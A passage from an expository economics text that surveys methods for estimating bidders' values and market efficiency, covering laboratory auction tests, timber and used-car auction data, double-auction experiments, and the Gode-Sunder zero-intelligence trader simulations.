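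Grundl (2023) avoids choosing between explanations because economists have not agreed on a replacement for the risk-neutral equilibrium. The method assumes only that people bid at least as much as that equilibrium predicts. In the example, assuming the three bidders bid between two-thirds of their values and their full values, a bid of 40 implies a value between 40 and 60. This interval is less precise than a single estimate, but it contains the true value of 50. Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani (2017), in *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, relax a different assumption and infer values without specifying what the bidders know about one another.

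### A test on bids with known values

In the field, nobody can check an estimated value against the true one. Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, avoided this problem by applying structural estimation methods to laboratory bids. They kept the induced values hidden until the estimates were ready, then compared the two.

The bids came from an experiment by Dyer, Kagel and Levin in which three groups of six MBA students at the University of Houston took part in 28 auctions each. Values were equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $30. For each value, a student wrote down one bid for a market of three bidders and another for a market of six, and a coin toss later decided which applied. This gave Bajari and Hortacsu bids from the same person with the same value under two levels of competition.

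With three bidders, the students typically bid between about 73 and 90 per cent of their values, compared with 67 per cent in the risk-neutral equilibrium. The example of bidding 80 per cent is close to what they did. Bids differed from the equilibrium by an average of $2.55 with three bidders and $0.94 with six.

Bajari and Hortacsu estimated the values under several assumptions about how the students chose their bids. One measure of error is the largest gap between the estimated and true distributions. For example, if 50 per cent of true values are at or below $15 but the estimate is 40 per cent, the gap at $15 is 10 percentage points.

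| Assumed behaviour | Largest gap, three bidders | Largest gap, six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, risk-neutral, all bidders alike | 18 points | 5 points |
| Equilibrium, risk-neutral, each bidder with their own bidding pattern | 5 points | 8 points |
| Equilibrium, risk-averse | 9 points | 7 points |
| Best response to the bids seen so far | 25 points | 8 points |

The first row shows the results for the method of Guerre and colleagues. With three bidders, it overestimated values, as expected from the example, placing many between $30 and $40 although none was above $30. With six bidders, a statistical test could not distinguish its estimates from the true distribution. Part of the reason is that the formula adds less to each bid when there are more rivals, so a mistaken assumption about shading causes a smaller error.

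Models that allow for imperfect reasoning did no better overall. The learning model in the last row had the largest error in the three-bidder case. Another model, in which bidders choose better bids more often but make random errors, estimated the highest value at about $38 with three bidders and the lowest at about $8 with six. The correct figures were $30 and $0. A bidder with a low value has almost no chance of beating five rivals, so nearly any low bid earns about the same. In the model, such bids are therefore about equally likely, which makes it hard to infer a bidder's value from a bid.

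For the risk-averse model, Bajari and Hortacsu first tried to estimate each student's risk aversion from the bids, but the results were implausibly high in two of the three groups. They then set it to a figure from earlier experiments. Somebody working with field data may not have such a figure.

They preferred the method in the second row, which estimates a separate distribution of bids for each person. They found it by accident and had no firm explanation for why it worked. It also needs many bids from each bidder, which field records often lack. If everyone overbids in the same way, the modified formula reduces to the original one, so in the 80 per cent example it would still overstate every value by a fifth. Its good result with three bidders must therefore come partly from the differences between these 18 students, or from the way the method handles small samples, and another group might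 not show it.

Bajari and Hortacsu concluded that the equilibrium models, despite widespread doubts about their realism, gave reasonable estimates, and better ones than the alternatives. The evidence supports this for auctions with six bidders. With three, the version closest to ordinary practice was wrong by enough to matter. They also warned that the stakes in the experiment were small. On average, departing from equilibrium cost a student $0.36 per auction with three bidders and $0.05 with six, so the students had little reason to correct their bidding. Companies bidding for large contracts have more reason to correct theirs, but their circumstances also vary in ways an analyst may not see.

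### Weaker assumptions for ascending auctions

In an English auction with private values, a loser's last bid may not reveal their value. In the theoretical model, the price rises smoothly and each bidder holds down a button until they want to leave. The best strategy is to stay in until the price reaches one's value, so a loser who follows it leaves at a price equal to their value. At real auctions, people call out bids when they like and sometimes jump well above the standing bid. A bidder may also say nothing because two others have already taken the price past that bidder's value.

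Haile and Tamer (2003), in *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, replaced the button model with the assumptions that bidders do not bid more than they are willing to pay and do not let a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat. Suppose three people's highest bids are 40, 70 and 72, and each new bid must be at least 1 higher than the last. The first person's value is then between 40 and 73, the second's between 70 and 73, and the winner's at least 72.

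The interval for the first person is wide, but many auctions together can give a much narrower answer. The second-highest value in an auction is at least as high as the second-highest bid. It is also no higher than the winning bid plus the minimum increment, since otherwise a second person would have kept bidding. If three values are independent draws and F is the chance that one of them is at or below some amount, the chance that the second-highest is at or below that amount is

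3F² − 2F³.

Suppose that in a large set of three-bidder auctions, the winning bid plus the increment is at most 100 in 50 per cent of auctions, and the second-highest bid is at most 100 in 60 per cent. Let F be the share of bidders with values of 100 or less. Solving 3F² − 2F³ = 0.5 gives a lower bound on F of 0.50, and solving 3F² − 2F³ = 0.6 gives an upper bound of 0.57. Haile and Tamer repeat this for every amount, combine the evidence from other ranks and numbers of bidders, and keep the tightest bounds.

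If bidders behave as in the button model, the upper and lower bounds meet and give the exact distribution, so relaxing that assumption loses no precision when it is true. If the lower bound on F is above the upper one by more than chance would explain, at least one assumption is wrong. For example, bidders may share information about the object's worth, or the objects may differ in ways that the records omit.

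Haile and Tamer also tested older methods on simulated auctions with six bidders. One method treats each losing bid as the bidder's value. In samples of 200 auctions with 5 per cent increments, the true distribution of values lay outside that method's 90 per cent confidence bands over most of its range, even with no jump bids. Another, which uses only the winning bid, did better but also gave poor results when a quarter of bids were jumps. All the simulated bidders obeyed Haile and Tamer's two assumptions, so small departures from the button model were enough to cause these errors.

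They then applied the bounds to US Forest Service auctions of timber contracts in Washington and Oregon between 1982 and 1990. Jump bidding was common, but the gap between the two highest bids was usually small, so the bounds on the distribution of values were tight. The median gap was $309, and the median winning bid was $55,623. The Forest Service also required bidders to register with a sealed bid, so its records include people who registered but never called out a bid.

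Haile and Tamer asked whether the government set its reserve prices too low. Reserves averaged about $54 per thousand board feet of timber. If letting a company cut the timber cost the government $20 per thousand board feet, the profit-maximising reserve was somewhere between $62 and $110. If it cost $80, the range was $98 to $126. Even at a cost of zero, the bottom of the range was slightly above the average reserve, so reserves were below the profit-maximising level at every cost they considered.

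The case for raising reserve prices was less clear. If the government's cost was $80, a reserve of $112 would have added between $7 and $15 per unit to profit, but between 28 and 46 per cent of tracts would have gone unsold, and the Forest Service's policy was to sell at least 85 per cent of the timber it offered. If the cost was $20, a reserve of $86 could have lowered profit by up to $3 or raised it by up to $7. Official estimates of the cost ranged from $18 to $113, depending on the area and on what they counted. Better information about the government's costs would have helped with this decision more than more precise estimates of bidders' values.

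Haile and Tamer's second assumption will not suit every auction. They mention online auctions with a fixed closing time, where someone can place a winning bid too late for others to respond. The assumption, that nobody lets a rival win at a price they would beat, also implies that the object goes to the bidder with the highest value, or to one within an increment of it. The equilibrium that Guerre and colleagues assume gives it to the highest-value bidder too. Because both methods assume an efficient or nearly efficient outcome, neither can show that the wrong bidder won, though both can recover demand and help a seller choose a reserve price.

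### Lost trades in used-car auctions

Larsen points out in *The losses from failed negotiations* that most empirical studies of bargaining assume it is efficient, which amounts to assuming that no failed deal was worth making. Measuring efficiency requires a method that does not assume it. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, found one by studying US wholesale auctions, where dealers buy used cars from other dealers and from large owners such as rental companies and banks. About 15 million cars a year pass through these auctions, and roughly 40 per cent of attempts to sell one fail.

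The seller sets a secret reserve price, and the car goes through an ascending auction. If the price reaches the reserve, the highest bidder gets the car. Otherwise the highest bidder may negotiate with the seller by telephone, with the auction price as the opening offer. The seller can accept it, walk away or make a counteroffer. Larsen had records of about 265,000 attempted sales at six auction houses between 2007 and 2010, including the offers in negotiations that failed.

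The auction stage gives an estimate of the buyers' values. The auctioneer raises the price in small steps, so the button model describes this auction better than it describes timber auctions. Bidding stops close to the second-highest value, and the distribution of all buyers' values can be inferred from the distribution of second-highest values, as in the timber auctions.

Larsen infers sellers' values from their responses to the opening offer, assuming only that a seller does not accept less than the car is worth to them and does not walk away from more. Suppose that at an offer of $6,000 for comparable cars, 60 per cent of sellers accept, 25 per cent walk away and 15 per cent make a counteroffer. At least 60 per cent must value the car at $6,000 or less, and at least 25 per cent must value it at $6,000 or more. The share with values of up to $6,000 is therefore between 60 and 75 per cent.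 The range is due to the sellers who make counteroffers, and among cars sold by dealers only about 15 per cent of attempts reached a counteroffer.

Theory allows many equilibria in this kind of bargaining, so it helped that Larsen did not have to specify how people choose their counteroffers. Larsen used the distributions of values and records of which negotiations succeeded at each combination of reserve and auction price. These gave a range for the surplus that the two sides realised and another for the surplus they could have realised.

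About 35 per cent of negotiations failed. In 17 to 24 per cent of all negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did but they did not trade, so roughly half to two-thirds of the failures were trades that would have benefited both sides. The lost surplus was 17 to 23 per cent of what was available on cars sold by dealers and 12 to 20 per cent on cars sold by large owners.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when buyer and seller have private values whose possible ranges overlap, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. Larsen estimated that the best possible procedure would lose only $9 to $59 per negotiation because of this limit. Actual bargaining fell short of that procedure by $377 to $1,123 on dealers' cars. Most of the loss must therefore come from something else, such as the telephone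 procedure or the habits traders have settled into, and the data do not distinguish between these causes.

These figures describe pairs of traders who had already met. A buyer who fails to get one car can bid on a similar one next week, so Larsen's estimate of a buyer's value is what this car is worth to them beyond the value of that option. The estimate can be used to work out how much more a given pair could have gained today, but not what would happen if every auction house adopted a better procedure, because the option of coming back next week would then also be worth more.

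The estimates also assume private values, though part of a used car's value is the same for every dealer. Larsen argues that dealers bid according to their own stock and customers, and sometimes have a buyer waiting. The records give the number of bidders only for auctions with online bidding, and even then only a minimum. Other researchers can check how much these choices matter, because the company allowed the records to be released as NBER's *Dealer Dealer Used Car Bargaining and Auction Data*. In *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, Larsen and Zhang (2021) have since used the secret reserve prices to estimate individual sellers' values.

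Larsen could measure efficiency because, unusually, each seller had to respond to a definite offer and the auction house recorded the response. Traders in a continuous double auction can instead wait, revise their orders or accept somebody else's, so we can infer much less about either side's value from a bid that nobody accepts.

### Predicting efficiency from an order book

Asikis and Nax knew of no method for recovering traders' values in continuous double auctions. They trained statistical models on laboratory markets to predict efficiency from the order book, the running list of bids and asks. Such a model could estimate the efficiency of a real market, where only the order book is available.

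The data came from 104 markets run by Ikica and co-authors, most of which repeated trading for ten rounds with the same values. To compare markets of different sizes, Asikis and Nax reduced the bids and asks to their deciles, the levels that divide them into tenths, and rescaled them so that the currency unit didn't matter. They also included the latest price, the market's rules, the round number and the number of trades so far. They trained the models on half the markets and tested them on the other half, repeating this for 50 random splits.

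The models predicted the round's allocative efficiency and the midpoint of the range of competitive equilibrium prices. The most flexible model, gradient-boosted trees, combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A simple linear model served as a comparison for prices, and two cruder predictions did so for efficiency. The first assumed that every market was fully efficient. The second was the usual efficiency of laboratory markets with the same rules and number of trades so far, regardless of the bids, asks and prices.

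The table shows the median error as a percentage of the true figure:

| Stage of trading | Efficiency: assume 100% | Efficiency: usual figure for similar markets | Efficiency: trees | Price: linear model | Price: trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, before any trade | 50.0 | 17.3 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 13.5 |
| First round, after a trade | 39.0 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| Later rounds, before any trade in the round | 17.1 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
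| Later rounds, after a trade | 13.4 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 5.1 |

The type of market also affected accuracy. In the first round, the trees' median error in predicting efficiency was 13.1 per cent in markets with fewer than 15 traders and 10.2 per cent in larger ones. In later rounds it was 6.7 per cent in both. The best model's error in predicting prices in later rounds was 7.0 per cent in small markets and 4.7 per cent in large ones. Efficiency was hardest to predict when traders could not see one another's orders or past prices. Many of these markets began with few trades or none, and nearly 46 per cent of their first-round observations had an efficiency below 60 per cent.

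The price predictions are the more convincing result. Removing the data on rules, rounds and number of trades left the trees' accuracy almost unchanged, so the bids and asks must contain a good deal of information about the equilibrium price. The range of equilibrium prices was often about 2 per cent wide, so an error of 5 per cent is close to the best one could expect.

The trees' efficiency predictions were barely more accurate than the usual figure for similar markets, and before the first trade of a later round they were slightly less accurate. When Asikis and Nax removed the market rules, round number and number of trades from the model's inputs, its error before the first trade rose from 16.8 to 31.6 per cent. The predictions depended mostly on the kind of market and how long the traders had been practising, and much less on the orders.

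A typical error of 6.6 per cent is also too large for some purposes. The market of eight traders reached 95.8 per cent efficiency after losing a third of its volume, and a model with this error could not reliably distinguish it from a perfectly efficient market. The model might still identify a market at 60 per cent efficiency, and Asikis and Nax suggest using predictions to flag trading sessions that seem to be going badly.

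For the models to work on real markets, traders' orders must relate to their values much as they did in the laboratory. Suppose laboratory buyers bid 90 per cent of their values and professional buyers bid 70 per cent. A bid of 63 then means a value of 70 in the laboratory but 90 in the field. A model trained on the laboratory buyers would estimate the professional's value at 70, for the same reason that the first-price formula gave wrong values for people who bid 80 per cent of theirs. Asikis and Nax did not have to write down a bidding strategy, but their models learned the strategies of the people in 104 laboratory markets.

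The values must also stay fixed long enough for a pattern to form. Laboratory traders had one unit each, could not resell it and usually kept the same value from round to round. On a stock exchange, values change with the news, and people buy to resell. Asikis and Nax propose starting with exchanges for electronic components, where manufacturers buy standard parts in weekly or monthly cycles. They acknowledge that most such platforms use sealed bids or requests for quotes, that buyers also care about quality and delivery, and that professionals plan further ahead than laboratory subjects. In their view, these difficulties strengthen the case for machine learning, because conventional theory fits such markets even worse. But a model trained in the laboratory is no more accurate in the field just because the theory fits poorly there.

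The real market's rules must resemble some in the training data, because the efficiency predictions depend heavily on them. Asikis and Nax trained the models on half of the markets of each type, so their published test was lenient and included no unfamiliar types. Training without any markets that have a particular price rule or level of information, then predicting efficiency in those markets, would be closer to what a real exchange would require. Asikis and Nax plan to try the models on other laboratory data and on new experiments, with the predictions registered in advance.

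Markets with professional traders and induced values would show whether experience changes the relation between orders and values, but they would not reproduce the real stakes or changing values of a working exchange. Asikis and Nax accept that they have yet to find a way to check predictions in the field, where nobody knows the true efficiency. Larsen's used-car records come closer than most field data to providing a check because they include secret reserve prices and definite refusals. However, they describe one buyer bargaining with one seller, and the models were trained on a different kind of market.

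## Running an auction market with human subjects

Asikis and Nax could check their predictions because experimenters had assigned every trader's value. To run such a market, experimenters assign values and back them with money, fix the trading rules, train the subjects, repeat the trading period, and compute how much of the possible surplus the traders realised. Assigning values matters most, because the equilibrium price and the efficiency figure are meaningful only if subjects act as though those values were their own.

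### Paying people to hold a value

A subject with an induced value receives the difference between that value and the price paid. No actual good changes hands, so the subject's own tastes apply only to the money.

The same idea works for a buyer who can buy several units. Let R(q) be the total amount the experimenter pays for q units and p the price of each. The buyer's profit is R(q) − pq, and U is the satisfaction the buyer gets from that much money. At the best quantity,

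U′ × (R′(q) − p) = 0.

Here U′ is the satisfaction from a little more money and R′(q) is the assigned value of one more unit. If U′ is positive, the term in brackets must be zero, so the buyer keeps buying until the assigned value of the next unit falls to the price. A rich student and a poor one would stop at the same unit. The experimenter can therefore work out demand, supply and the equilibrium price before the experiment starts.

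Smith set out this induced-value theory in 1976. It rests on nonsatiation, the condition that people always prefer more money to less. Smith also warned that the effort of deciding, the enjoyment of the game and concern for other people's earnings could each upset the assigned values. In 1982 he restated the conditions in roughly the form that experimenters now use:

| Condition | What breaks it | Usual remedy |
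|---|---|---|
| More money is always better | Imaginary money or points that buy nothing | Pay cash |
| Pay depends on what the subject does in the market | A flat fee, or course credit for turning up | Make trading profits most of the pay |
| Pay outweighs the effort and the fun of trading | Gains of a few cents, boredom, a taste for action | Raise the pay, or add a small commission on each trade |
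| Subjects care only about their own pay | Seeing that somebody else is earning far more | Tell subjects only their own values, and pay them in private |

A small commission on each trade gives subjects a reason to make trades that would otherwise earn them nothing. A buyer with a value of 70 cents gains nothing by paying 70 cents and may not bother, although the equilibrium prediction can include that trade. Experimenters found that such trades often failed to happen until they paid subjects a few cents for each one. The commission also slightly changes the prices at which subjects can trade without losing money. With a commission of 5 cents, the same buyer can pay up to 75 cents.

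### Setting up the market

Barbara Ikica and co-authors ran the 104 markets from which Asikis and Nax took their data. According to an early account, *Feedback effects in the experimental double auction with private information* (Ikica, 2019), the standard market had ten buyers with values from 103 to 148 cents and ten sellers with costs from 73 to 118 cents, both in steps of five cents. Ranking these values and costs as in the market of eight gives eight worthwhile trades, an equilibrium price of 108 to 113 cents and a maximum surplus of 320 cents.

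The designers avoided an equilibrium price of 100 because people like round numbers. A trade at a round equilibrium price may reflect habit instead of supply and demand. *A classroom market experiment* covers 243 markets that university teachers ran with first-year students. The equilibrium prices were £20 and £30, and trades clustered at multiples of five.

The experimenter then has to set the trading rules in detail. Kimbrough and Smyth (2018), in *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, used an oral auction in which four buyers and four sellers called out offers in multiples of ten cents. The usual rules for standing offers applied, and a period ended when nobody wanted to trade any more. Many computerised markets close at a fixed time instead, which gives traders a reason to hold back until the last seconds.

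Experimenters also choose whether to block trades at a loss. In one of Kimbrough and Smyth's sessions, units sold for $19 and $20 when no buyer had a value above $17.70. Blocking such bids prevents expensive mistakes but removes the clearest sign that a subject has misunderstood the instructions.

Kimbrough and Smyth read the instructions aloud and worked through examples of how to calculate earnings. They spread the subjects around the room and banned conversation, since traders who can talk may agree on a price. Sessions lasted one to two hours. Subjects received 7 Canadian dollars for arriving on time and between $1.00 and $93.50 from trading.

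At the start of each new period the subjects get the same values again and trade afresh. Repetition lets them learn what prices to expect, and lets the researcher see whether prices settle. Smith measured this with a coefficient of convergence, the typical distance of prices from the equilibrium price P\*, as a share of P\*:

α = √(average of (P − P\*)²) / P\*.

If the equilibrium price is $2.00 and three units sell for $1.80, $1.90 and $2.10, the average squared distance is 0.02, its square root is about 14 cents, and α is 7.1 per cent. The formula measures distance from the equilibrium price, not the average price, so a market in which everyone trades at the same wrong price still has a high α. The experimenter must calculate allocative efficiency separately, from the list of who traded.

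### Sixty years of convergence

The first market in Smith's 1962 paper had an equilibrium price of $2.00 and six equilibrium trades. In the first period α was 11.8 per cent, so prices were typically about 24 cents from the equilibrium. By the fifth period α had fallen to 3.5 per cent, or about 7 cents. The traders knew only their own values or costs, and Smith did not pay them for their trades in the early sessions.

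Five periods with one group of students prove little alone, but the result has held up in far larger samples. Ikica and co-authors set out to reproduce it and to find conditions under which it would fail. They varied three things:

- **Information.** In the "black box" markets, traders saw nobody else's bids, asks or prices, and did not know exactly how the market set the price. Other traders saw past prices and the orders on one or both sides.
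- **Price rule.** The earlier order set the price, or chance did, or the market maker kept the gap between bid and ask.
- **Size and shape.** Besides the standard ten buyers and ten sellers, some markets had 20 buyers or 20 sellers, and some ran for 50 rounds instead of ten.

*Competitive Market Behavior* reports results from more than 1,700 subjects and over 80,000 bids and asks. Prices converged after a few periods. They usually started below the equilibrium, which favored buyers, partly because buyers bargained more aggressively than sellers at first.

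This is strong evidence for convergence in general, but weaker evidence on differences between treatments, because the markets were spread over many combinations. Ikica's 2019 list has 17 combinations, with four to eight markets each. A researcher who wants to know how much the price rule matters when traders see only their own side's orders is therefore comparing two small groups of markets.

The largest body of evidence comes from MobLab, an online platform that economics teachers use to run standard experiments in class. Its pooled records contain 9,023 trading periods from ten countries and regions. In the most common market, five buyers and five sellers could each trade up to three units, and the equilibrium was 13 trades at a price of 110 to 114. Within a period, prices began about 15 per cent above the equilibrium on average and moved to within 2 per cent of it. Across markets, the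 number of trades closely followed the equilibrium prediction but was about 10 per cent below it.

Average efficiency was only 81.5 per cent, and the average α was 28 per cent. However, most classes played just one or two periods, and most students earned no money from their trades. Only 469 of the periods were a group's fourth or later. In a curve fitted to the data, α falls to about 9 per cent after 25 periods, while efficiency is steady at about 92 per cent. More practice would bring prices closer to equilibrium, but about 8 per cent of the surplus would still be lost. About half the lost surplus came from trades involving people who should not have traded, and the rest from worthwhile trades that never took place.

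Prices started too high in MobLab's markets and too low in those of Ikica and co-authors. The markets differ in pay, software and assigned values, any of which could explain this. Prices converged in both, but buyers do not always have an early advantage.

The MobLab records give less reason to worry about the subjects' nationality. Only 18 per cent of the variation in closing prices between countries reflected real differences rather than sampling noise. Students on the same platform also played a bargaining game in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, and the figure for those offers was 87 per cent. Local ideas of fairness seem to have less influence when several traders compete than when two people bargain.

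The trading rules matter more. *A classroom market experiment* used simple values like those in many auction experiments, but students walked around the room and bargained in pairs, as in Chamberlin's markets. The average price, rounded to the nearest pound, equalled the equilibrium price in about 5 per cent of markets and was within £4 of it in about 70 per cent. Around 60 per cent of markets had too many trades, as Chamberlin had found. When a class repeated a market with the same values, the average price moved closer to equilibrium in only 55 per cent of sessions. Two rounds give little time for learning, but many of Smith's successors saw clearer movement towards equilibrium over similarly short spans when all offers were public.

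### When one side gets everything

The usual markets give both sides a reasonable profit at the equilibrium price. Experimenters can make the test harder by giving every buyer the same value, every seller the same cost, and one side more units than the other. If buyers want 16 units and sellers have 11, buyers compete until the price reaches their full value, and sellers take the entire surplus. Any price between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value would be just as efficient, so efficiency alone doesn't explain why the price would rise that far.

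Smith found that prices in such markets converged when traders knew only their own values, but did not converge reliably in four early sessions where he told them everyone's values and costs. This seemed to conflict with William Stanley Jevons's claim in 1871 that a market is theoretically perfect only when all traders know the conditions of supply and demand. Smith suggested that sellers who could see how little they were about to earn held out for more, and that buyers gave way, either from a sense of fairness or for fear of missing a trade.

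Kimbrough and Smyth asked whether information was the cause. Every buyer in their markets had a value of $17.70 and every seller a cost of $15.40, with a commission of 25 cents per unit for each trader. In most sessions everyone knew all of this. The experimenters varied which side had extra units and whether the excess was five units or one.

The size of the excess supply or demand determines whether a trader has market power, meaning the ability to move the price profitably by trading fewer units. Suppose each of four buyers wants four units and the sellers have 11 in total. If one buyer leaves, the others still want 12, so the price stays at $17.70. If the sellers instead have 15 units, a buyer who stops after two reduces total demand to 14. The sellers then have one unit too many, and competition among them pushes the price down towards $15.40. At that price the buyer earns $5.10 on the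 two units, including commission. Buying all four at $17.70 would earn only the commission, $1.00 in total.

The table shows results from markets in which traders had full information. The price gaps are estimates from a regression, in Canadian dollars:

| Market | Equilibrium price | Price gap, period 1 | Price gap, period 5 | Share of efficient trades made, period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers want 5 units too many | 17.70 | −1.43 | +0.04 | 95% |
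| Buyers want 1 unit too many | 17.70 | −1.54 | −0.83 | 88% |
| Sellers have 5 units too many | 15.40 | +0.23 | +0.08 | 98% |
| Sellers have 1 unit too many | 15.40 | +0.44 | +0.32 | 95% |

With five extra units, prices reached the equilibrium even though everyone could see how unequal the earnings would be, but with only one they did not, and buyers with market power moved prices further than sellers did. Kimbrough and Smyth then ran four sessions with one extra buyer's unit and private values. Prices stayed away from equilibrium there too, so the failure did not require full information.

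These results weaken Smith's explanation but do not rule it out. Each full-information treatment had four groups, including one from a longer session, and the new markets differed from Smith's in the number of traders, the units each could trade and the commission. Full information does not reliably prevent convergence, but it might in some designs.

The role of market power is also less clear than it appears from the table. Kimbrough and Smyth found little sign that individual buyers or sellers were withholding units. Reducing the excess from five units to one gives traders market power, but it also weakens competition, because when buyers want 16 units and 15 are available, hardly any buyer risks going without. The experiment changes both at once. Keeping the same excess but splitting the units among more traders would help to separate their effects.

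A small number of traders does not by itself cause the problem. In *Competition with indivisibilities and few traders*, Martinelli, Wang and Zheng (2022) analysed a simplified trading game and proved that every equilibrium with active trading is competitive if and only if at least two buyers and two sellers are willing to trade at every competitive price. The market of eight meets this condition. In the double auction, a trader has little reason to withhold units in a single period, because trading them at the last moment would be more profitable. Withholding can be profitable only if it changes what others expect in later periods, which exist because the experimenter repeats the market.

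### When buyers can resell

In most experiments a subject is either a buyer or a seller and cannot resell. This design suits markets for fresh fish better than markets for shares or grain. Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020), in *Randomized Double Auctions*, let subjects at the University of Hawaii both buy and sell. Each of eight to twelve subjects received a random "harvest" every period. The values of units kept were the same for everyone: 275 for the first, 225 for the second, and 50 less for each further unit. Subjects with a poor harvest had reason to buy and those with a good one had reason to sell, so roles and equilibrium prices kept changing.

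Prices still moved close to the equilibrium within each period, and in almost 90 per cent of cases individuals ended up trading in the predicted direction. But average efficiency started at only 65 to 85 per cent, rising with experience, and subjects made far more trades than predicted. In periods when there was little to gain from trade, heavy trading could push efficiency below zero.

Resale can leave traders worse off in total than if they had not traded. Suppose two traders hold three units each. The seller values a third unit at 175, and the buyer values a fourth at 125. If the buyer pays 180 for the seller's third unit, hoping to resell it for 200, the seller gains 5. If the buyer can't resell it before the period ends, the buyer loses 55, and together they lose 50. Subjects with nothing to gain in equilibrium did much of this trading, perhaps because they had nothing else to do. They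 may not have met the condition that subjects care more about money than about the fun of trading.

The Hawaii markets differed from the usual design in two ways: supply varied at random, and traders could resell. Sherstyuk and colleagues cite earlier experiments that allowed resale under steady conditions and also found lower efficiency and more trading, so the random harvests cannot be the whole explanation. Making some subjects natural buyers and others natural sellers raised efficiency, although speculation continued. The high efficiency of Smith's markets is therefore partly due to a design in which everyone has a fixed role and a reason to trade each unit only once.

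### What the subjects were thinking, and what was at stake

The experimenter knows every trader's value and every bid, but not the rule each trader uses to choose bids based on that value. Subjects in a continuous double auction cannot write down a complete plan, so researchers compare the trading patterns with those that different rules would produce.

The MobLab data show how inconclusive experiments with human subjects can be. Two theories in which traders think about when to accept an offer predict that the people with the most to gain trade first. The data fit this prediction, with a correlation of −0.54 between a buyer's value and their place in the order of trading, and a similar pattern for sellers' costs. But those theories also predict that successive price changes within a period are either uncorrelated or positively correlated. The actual correlation was −0.46, close to the −0.5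 predicted for traders who bid at random.

Successive price changes would have a correlation of −0.5 if each price were an independent draw with variance σ². A high price raises the change before it and lowers the change after it, so the covariance of the two changes is −σ². Each change has variance 2σ², which makes the correlation −1/2. The students were not necessarily bidding at random, since other rules could also make prices bounce. The order of trading fits the more strategic theories better in small markets than in large ones, so a single rule may not describe both.

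Risk attitudes add to the difficulty. U disappears in the derivation of induced values because the buyer knows the profit from each choice, but it still matters when the buyer is deciding whether to wait. In the market of eight, the buyer with value 100 could gain 25 at once or perhaps 32 by waiting. A buyer who cares only about expected money needs a 78 per cent chance of success to make waiting worthwhile. If the buyer's satisfaction is the square root of the gain, the chance must exceed √25/√32, or 88 per cent. Two subjects who have the same assigned value and both believe the chance is 80 per cent may therefore act differently, and the experimenter cannot tell from their bids whether they differ in their beliefs or in their attitude to risk.

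The sums at stake are often tiny. In Ikica's standard market, 20 people share at most 320 cents a round, an average of 16 cents each. The eighth buyer and eighth seller have only 5 cents to divide between them, so ignoring the market for a round costs either of them almost nothing. In the MobLab classes where the form of reward is known, behaviour differed little between types of reward, but too few classes used real money to show what larger stakes would do.

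Sessions of an hour or two also give subjects little time to build a reputation or learn from a bad season. A dealer who will meet the same customers next month has reasons to be generous or stubborn that a student lacks. Ikica and co-authors ran some markets for 50 rounds instead of ten, which gave subjects more practice at the same task but not the experience of a career in trading.

Assigning values to subjects removes a stage of the trader's work. A restaurant owner at a fish auction has to guess how many people will order turbot that evening, while a subject is given a sheet that states the good's value as 70. Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht (2022) point out in *Testing the Hayek hypothesis* that the economist Friedrich Hayek thought competition itself helps people discover how much they value things. If Hayek was right, high efficiency in the laboratory shows that an auction can allocate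 goods well among people who already know their values, but does not show how well it helps them discover those values.

### Card traders with assigned values

One way to test whether laboratory results carry over is to keep the assigned values and change the people. List (2004), in *Testing neoclassical competitive theory in multi-lateral decentralized markets*, did this in existing markets for sports cards and collector pins, using participants who already traded such items. List assigned them values or costs, and so knew the equilibrium, but they had to find partners and bargain for themselves without a central auction. Prices tended to approach the predicted equilibrium over a few market periods.

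This was a harder test than Smith's in one respect, because the traders had no public list of bids and asks to guide them. It was also closer to how people ordinarily trade cards. The result makes it unlikely that convergence is limited to students or to the double auction. But it contrasts with the classroom haggling, where repeating a market did not reliably bring prices closer to equilibrium. Experience may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different values and different numbers of periods.

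Experience does not always help. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues reviewed field experiments on markets and found broad support for the idea that people realise most of the gains from trade without central direction or full information. They also found that in some settings, experienced traders or wider price information reduced those gains. A skilled bargainer, for example, can lose a trade by holding out for a better price.

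List's traders knew they were taking part in an experiment, so the worries about scrutiny and about who volunteers remain. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues explain that no refinement of the design could remove these worries, because an experimenter cannot assign values to people without their knowledge. The experiment shows how card traders behave when they are told what a card is worth to them. Measuring how efficiently they trade their own cards would require the values they themselves place on those cards, which are in neither the experimenter's sheet nor the record of sales.

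## Simulating traders who bid at random

Laboratory markets reliably realise most of the possible surplus, but the experiments do not show whether this is due to the traders or the rules. Experimenters can change the rules but cannot stop people from thinking, so one way to test the rules on their own is to program simulated traders that do not think.

In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder recounts how he and Gode came to write such traders almost by accident. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many reports blamed on program trading, Sunder taught a course on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University. The students traded by keyboard, then wrote programs to trade for them, and then asked him to enter one too. Gode and Sunder's entry was one line of code that picked a random price at which the trader would not lose money. When 12 copies traded with one another, prices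 came close to equilibrium and efficiency was about 99 per cent. Gode and Sunder assumed there was a bug. They searched for months and found several, but fixing them did not change the result.

### The algorithm

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared two versions of the program. Both are zero-intelligence traders, meaning that they bid at random. The constrained version may not trade at a loss, and the unconstrained version may. A trading period works as follows:

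1. Each buyer has a list of values and each seller a list of costs. Buyers must buy their highest-value unit first, and sellers must sell their lowest-cost unit first.
2. A trader names a price for one unit. Unconstrained traders pick any price from 0 to 200 with equal probability. A constrained buyer picks from 0 up to the value of the next unit, and a constrained seller picks from the cost of the next unit up to 200.
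3. The usual rules for standing orders apply, with trades at the earlier order's price. Each trade cancels all standing orders, and the process starts again until time runs out.

The traders store no information from one period to the next. Modeling Commons' *Zero Intelligence Trading Updated* is a version anyone can run, in which each trader has one unit and the computer randomly picks who quotes next.

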